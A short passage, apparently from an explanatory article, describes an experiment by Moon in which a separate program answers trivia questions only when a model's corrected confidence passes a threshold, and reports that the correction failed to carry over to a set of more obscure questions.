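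Moon did better by leaving the decision to a separate program, which gave the model's answer only when its corrected confidence was above the threshold. This answered 46% of the questions and gained 0.092 points. But fitting the correction required questions with known answers, and the correction didn't always work on other questions. When Moon fitted it to one set of trivia questions and used it on a set that included more obscure facts, with a threshold of 75%, the result was worse than never answering.
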